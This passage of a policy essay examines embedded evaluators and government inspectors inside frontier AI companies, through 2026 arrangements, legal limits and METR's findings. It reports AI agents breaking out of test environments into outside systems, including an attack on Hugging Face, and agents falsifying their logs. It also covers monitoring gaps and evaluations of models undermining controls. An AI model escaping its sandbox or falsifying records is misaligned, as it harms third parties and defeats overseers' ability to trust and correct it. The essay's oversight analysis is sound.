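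| Design | Employer | Access | Powers | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Katzke's liaisons | US government | Broad, not defined further | None specified | Government, no agency named |
| Wills's supervisors | Government regulator | Documents, meetings, staff and test results | Delay, change or undo deployments; revoke licences | The regulator |
| Bennett's dedicated teams | Government regulator | As for Wills, plus automated data and white-box access | As for Wills | The regulator |
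| AI Frontiers' inspectors | US and Chinese governments | Premises, and read-only access to logs, code and messages | Enforce agreed limits on AI development | Their own governments |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues' supervisors | Independent body | The same as an employee | Halt listed actions | A senior manager, then the board, then the independent body |

On funding, Bennett notes that financial regulators usually charge fees to the firms they regulate. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a pooled fund run by an independent body, so that no company directly pays the people who scrutinize it. With only a handful of companies contributing, each would pay a large share, and a company that disliked its inspectors could threaten to leave the fund unless the levy were compulsory.

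### Security, secrecy and expertise

Inspectors who can see a company's most sensitive work are an obvious target for spies. Bennett proposes doing white-box tests at the company's offices and never taking a copy of the weights. US bank regulators' new limits on sending out examination data follow the same logic. Protecting sensitive material from spies is the best practical reason for having inspectors on site at least some of the time.

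It protects the weights better than it protects ideas, which an inspector can memorize. Bennett thinks supervisors will rarely need to see training algorithms. But he is most worried about models that do AI research, which can produce better training algorithms, so supervisors may need to see more than he expects. On the broader worry about trade secrets, AI Frontiers argues that they leak anyway, as researchers change jobs and foreign states steal what they want. But further leaks could still do harm, and the argument is harder to defend when some of the inspectors are Chinese officials than when all of them work for the US government.

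If AI supervisors promised confidentiality, as bank examiners do, the public might learn no more about their findings than it does about the OCC's private warnings to banks. An August 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would combine confidential filings with an annual report of aggregate results. With so few companies, such a report may reveal which company it describes or be too vague to be useful. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing a summary of each important decision, including who made it and whether anyone challenged it, while keeping the technical evidence private. This is closer to the NRC's practice and would give outsiders something to check.

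Recruiting qualified inspectors may be harder than funding them. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly moved into private companies, which can pay far more than the government. Wills hopes that some experts would accept lower pay for a public role with decision-making power, and expects supervision to build the government's knowledge over time. But an AI company can release several models in the time the NRC took to train a senior resident inspector.

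Bennett's teams would mainly check whether a company manages its risks properly, as bank examiners do, and could call in specialists for the hardest technical questions, so not every supervisor would have to be a leading researcher. Leicht is more sceptical, and thinks a company's safety team would go quiet if government staff joined its Slack channel. He also finds government inspectors too intrusive, and compares them with Chinese Communist Party officials inside companies. He prefers private evaluators with government backing, but admits that the government would need some expertise of its own to oversee them.

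Wills and Bennett both worry that supervisors would take on so many duties that they lost focus on the worst risks. Bennett would leave matters such as privacy and discrimination to other regulators, though he admits this would be difficult. The Council on Foreign Relations, by contrast, argues that the public would not trust a body that studied only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. A narrow remit set out in law would at least make it harder for a government to give inspectors unrelated work, like the tracking of researchers in Cheng and Katzke's scenario.

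Employees could also hide information from supervisors, who depend on the company to select and organize most of what they read. Even a rule that all business must go through company systems cannot stop employees from talking privately. Bennett replies that companies have a reason to cooperate, since a supervisor who suspects concealment will investigate further, and that evasion is a bigger problem for regulators with less access. AI Frontiers adds that most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of experiments, and that inspectors could use AI to search these records. Inspectors would be unwise to rely only on the company's own AI for this, given that OpenAI's agents falsified their logs.

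### Warrants and the need for a new law

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects businesses as well as homes, but the courts make an exception for "closely regulated" industries. The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) upheld a warrantless search of a Brooklyn junkyard. It required that the government have a substantial interest in regulating the industry and a need for warrantless inspections, and that the law limit their time, place and scope. The junkyard rules were fairly new, so AI's short regulatory history might not rule out the exception, but the Court also treated dismantling cars as a branch of an older regulated trade. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to extend the exception to hotels, which it said did not pose a comparable risk to public welfare. It had recognized only four closely regulated industries, which Proskauer's *Supreme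 Court Invalidates Los Angeles Law Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records* (2015) lists as liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Congress could argue that frontier AI is dangerous enough to be a fifth, but it might lose. Companies would then probably need a chance to contest a demand before complying, which the Court now expects of most inspection programmes, according to Little's *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*. This would slow inspectors down without making the whole system unlawful. A licence that required companies to accept inspection might avoid some of these disputes, although a court could still object to its terms. The government would almost certainly need a new statute for any robust oversight, according to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. Existing powers, such as the Defense Production Act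 and export controls, might achieve some of the same goals in the meantime.

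## Embedded evaluators in 2026 and the role of government

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside safety staff work inside their offices. These embedded evaluators come from private organizations and have access only because the companies agreed to it, so they are not resident inspectors in the NRC's sense. But they are the closest thing the AI industry has had, and their first months provide some evidence on questions that earlier proposals could discuss only in theory.

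### The summer's incidents and the September promises

The companies acted after a run of incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had asked them to touch. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems, and that Meta also disclosed an incident. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a later New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. An inspector who talked regularly to OpenAI's staff might have heard those warnings, but might not have acted on them.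 Examiners at Wells Fargo did little in response to 700 whistleblower complaints.

In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) with a plan to slow the improvement of AI models. He thought the Hugging Face attack had done little damage, but feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. As a first step he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, and called on governments to require the same of other companies.

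*Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) describes a plan to give evaluators desks, access badges and the right to publish their main findings, including what access they could not get, without editorial control. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, supported the plan within hours.

Apollo Research, a private evaluator, made the technical case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders had usually tested a model shortly before its release. Those tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo added, as Ball and Ramakrishnan had, that many risks lie in a company's procedures. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but Bennett had made much the same argument about models in internal use.

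On 29 September President Trump and the heads or representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the Accord, each company developing frontier models should monitor their capabilities and alignment, meaning whether the models behave as their developers intend. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess it. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

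An auditor could arguably do this in an annual visit, so the Accord is much weaker than a promise of employee-like access. It also creates no legal duties. Mascellino reported that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start" (Basu quotes both).

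### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and that Anthropic can require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

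Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish. Under Anthropic's stated criteria, independent evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially, but it pays Accenture. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company admitted when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better.

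OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September, including that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, it named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrow subject. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them (Apollo Research, 2026, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*). METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.

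Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw written reasoning. OpenAI approves each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

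OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions. Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about internal-only models, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. The publication ban is a serious restriction because the public has no other way to learn about models used only internally.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | NRC residents |
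|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Agreement with the company | Agreement with the company | Federal regulation |
| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks, with a longer assessment planned for 2027 | Up to seven years per inspector |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, tests and records | Anywhere in the plant, without an escort |
| Payment from the company | None for its November assessment | None, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment | None to the inspector |
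| Publication | METR publishes, with redactions | Transluce publishes, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models | The NRC publishes |
| If the company will not fix a problem | METR can publish its conclusions | Transluce can go to the board committee and publish | The NRC can order a shutdown |

Altman had promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo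 can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

These rules would discourage anyone with a complaint about management from raising it. NRC residents, by contrast, take safety complaints directly from plant employees. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also said that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let in credible evaluators, but sees the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

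Even with better access, evaluators would not have the legal position of a bank examiner. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. A national bank cannot lawfully send its examiners away for findings it dislikes. If Anthropic ended its arrangement with METR, METR could embarrass the company by saying so, but would have no right to go back in.

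Gyges also doubts METR's independence and thinks it has too few staff. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Kwak described social ties as one of the routes to cultural capture, and METR's existed before anyone was embedded. Rotating METR's staff every few years, as the NRC and the Federal Reserve do with theirs, would not help much if they all belong to the same small community.

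### What the evaluators have found

Outside access has already produced findings that the public would not otherwise have. In October METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, but that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. That month METR also found gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents.

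In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at the company between 12 August and 29 October, and that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

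Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that report was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR could make this modest correction only because it had read the private version.

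Readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, however. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR's report is therefore more open than the OCC's confidential warnings to banks.

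METR's team was also small, with two and a half full-time people. That is about a fifth of the average team that the New York Fed assigned to each of its largest firms in 2014, though METR was studying one question rather than supervising a whole company. Access alone will not make up for a lack of time or skill. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes.

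### Why government staff are not inside

The US government has a centre for testing frontier models, CAISI, in the Commerce Department. It became CAISSI in the autumn, when Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre works through voluntary agreements with companies, so it has no right to station inspectors in their offices. It is also small and would need many more staff to supply teams on the scale Bennett proposes.

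On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. On 2 June 2026 he signed a new order that set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release, according to PPC Land. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step, Fortune (2026) reported. The government can have access for up to 30 days before a model comes out, but this leaves out any earlier internal use. The system also depends on companies continuing to volunteer. In September, only days before Amodei promised to let private evaluators in, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

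The American system has not been entirely voluntary in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis in October called the result a de facto licensing system. The government can therefore already block companies' products, but without the settled rules and regular inspections that normally come with a licence.

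### The objection from political control

A government that stationed inspectors inside AI companies might use them to punish companies it disliked or to make companies serve its ends. The usual defences against regulatory capture do not address this risk.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why companies might worry. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*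 (2026).

The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. An inspector with good access would see how the company influenced them, including what it trained them to refuse to do. Notes the inspector took for safety purposes could then become evidence in a dispute about military contracts.

The Associated Press has also reported on requests for staff at the government's testing centre to report informally to the White House. Informal reports are worrying mainly because they leave no record. GAO made a similar complaint about bankers who bypassed examiners and went to senior OCC managers. In both cases, an outsider could not tell whether a safety judgement had changed for a good reason.

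These episodes only partly support the objection, because the government blocked Anthropic's models and designated the company without having any inspectors inside it. Keeping inspectors out would not remove those powers. It would deny officials some information they could misuse, but also information that might show a restriction to be unnecessary. If a resident team had published a favourable report on Anthropic's models in May, the Commerce Department might have found it harder to justify forcing the models' withdrawal in June.

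The usual protection is to put inspectors in an independent agency whose leaders serve fixed terms, so that a president cannot easily replace them over one decision. The NRC has this structure, but in 2025 Trump still signed an order to reform it. Formal independence is therefore useful but not sufficient. If inspectors also had to publish their findings at regular intervals, as the NRC does, outsiders could see when an agency acted against its staff's advice. Logging every contact between the White House and the inspectors would also help, and would cost very little.

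AI evaluators can't always publish everything they find, as METR's redactions show, and a government might classify findings that embarrassed it. Private evaluators are less exposed to White House instructions, but if they needed a government licence to work, an administration could threaten to withdraw it from an evaluator who was too critical, or too friendly to a company it disliked.

### Proposals for a law

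In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. His criticism applies to both the embedded evaluators and the wider plan, since a company that designs its own inspection can decide what the inspectors see.

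Amodei does not defend self-regulation as a complete solution. On 30 November he set out principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Every frontier company would have to give embedded evaluators roughly employee-like access. The other two principles would slow the use of AI to improve AI and the industry's overall pace of progress.

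This would fix the main weakness of the present arrangements, because a company could no longer send evaluators away when it wished. It would also cover internal use, which the June order largely misses. But Amodei had described embedded evaluators in September as third parties, so the evaluators inside the company would presumably still be private, while the government would have the power to block a model. The evaluators would need a clear legal duty to report serious problems to the agency, and protection from both the company and the government when they did. Otherwise the agency might learn of a danger only from a redacted public report.

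Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Anthropic's proposals have met with little enthusiasm elsewhere. Some of the doubts come from people who want stronger regulation. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic, which leaked in October, would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, did not think it was clearly better than passing no bill at all.

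Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has said AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto any regulation the Democrats pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety, but overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.
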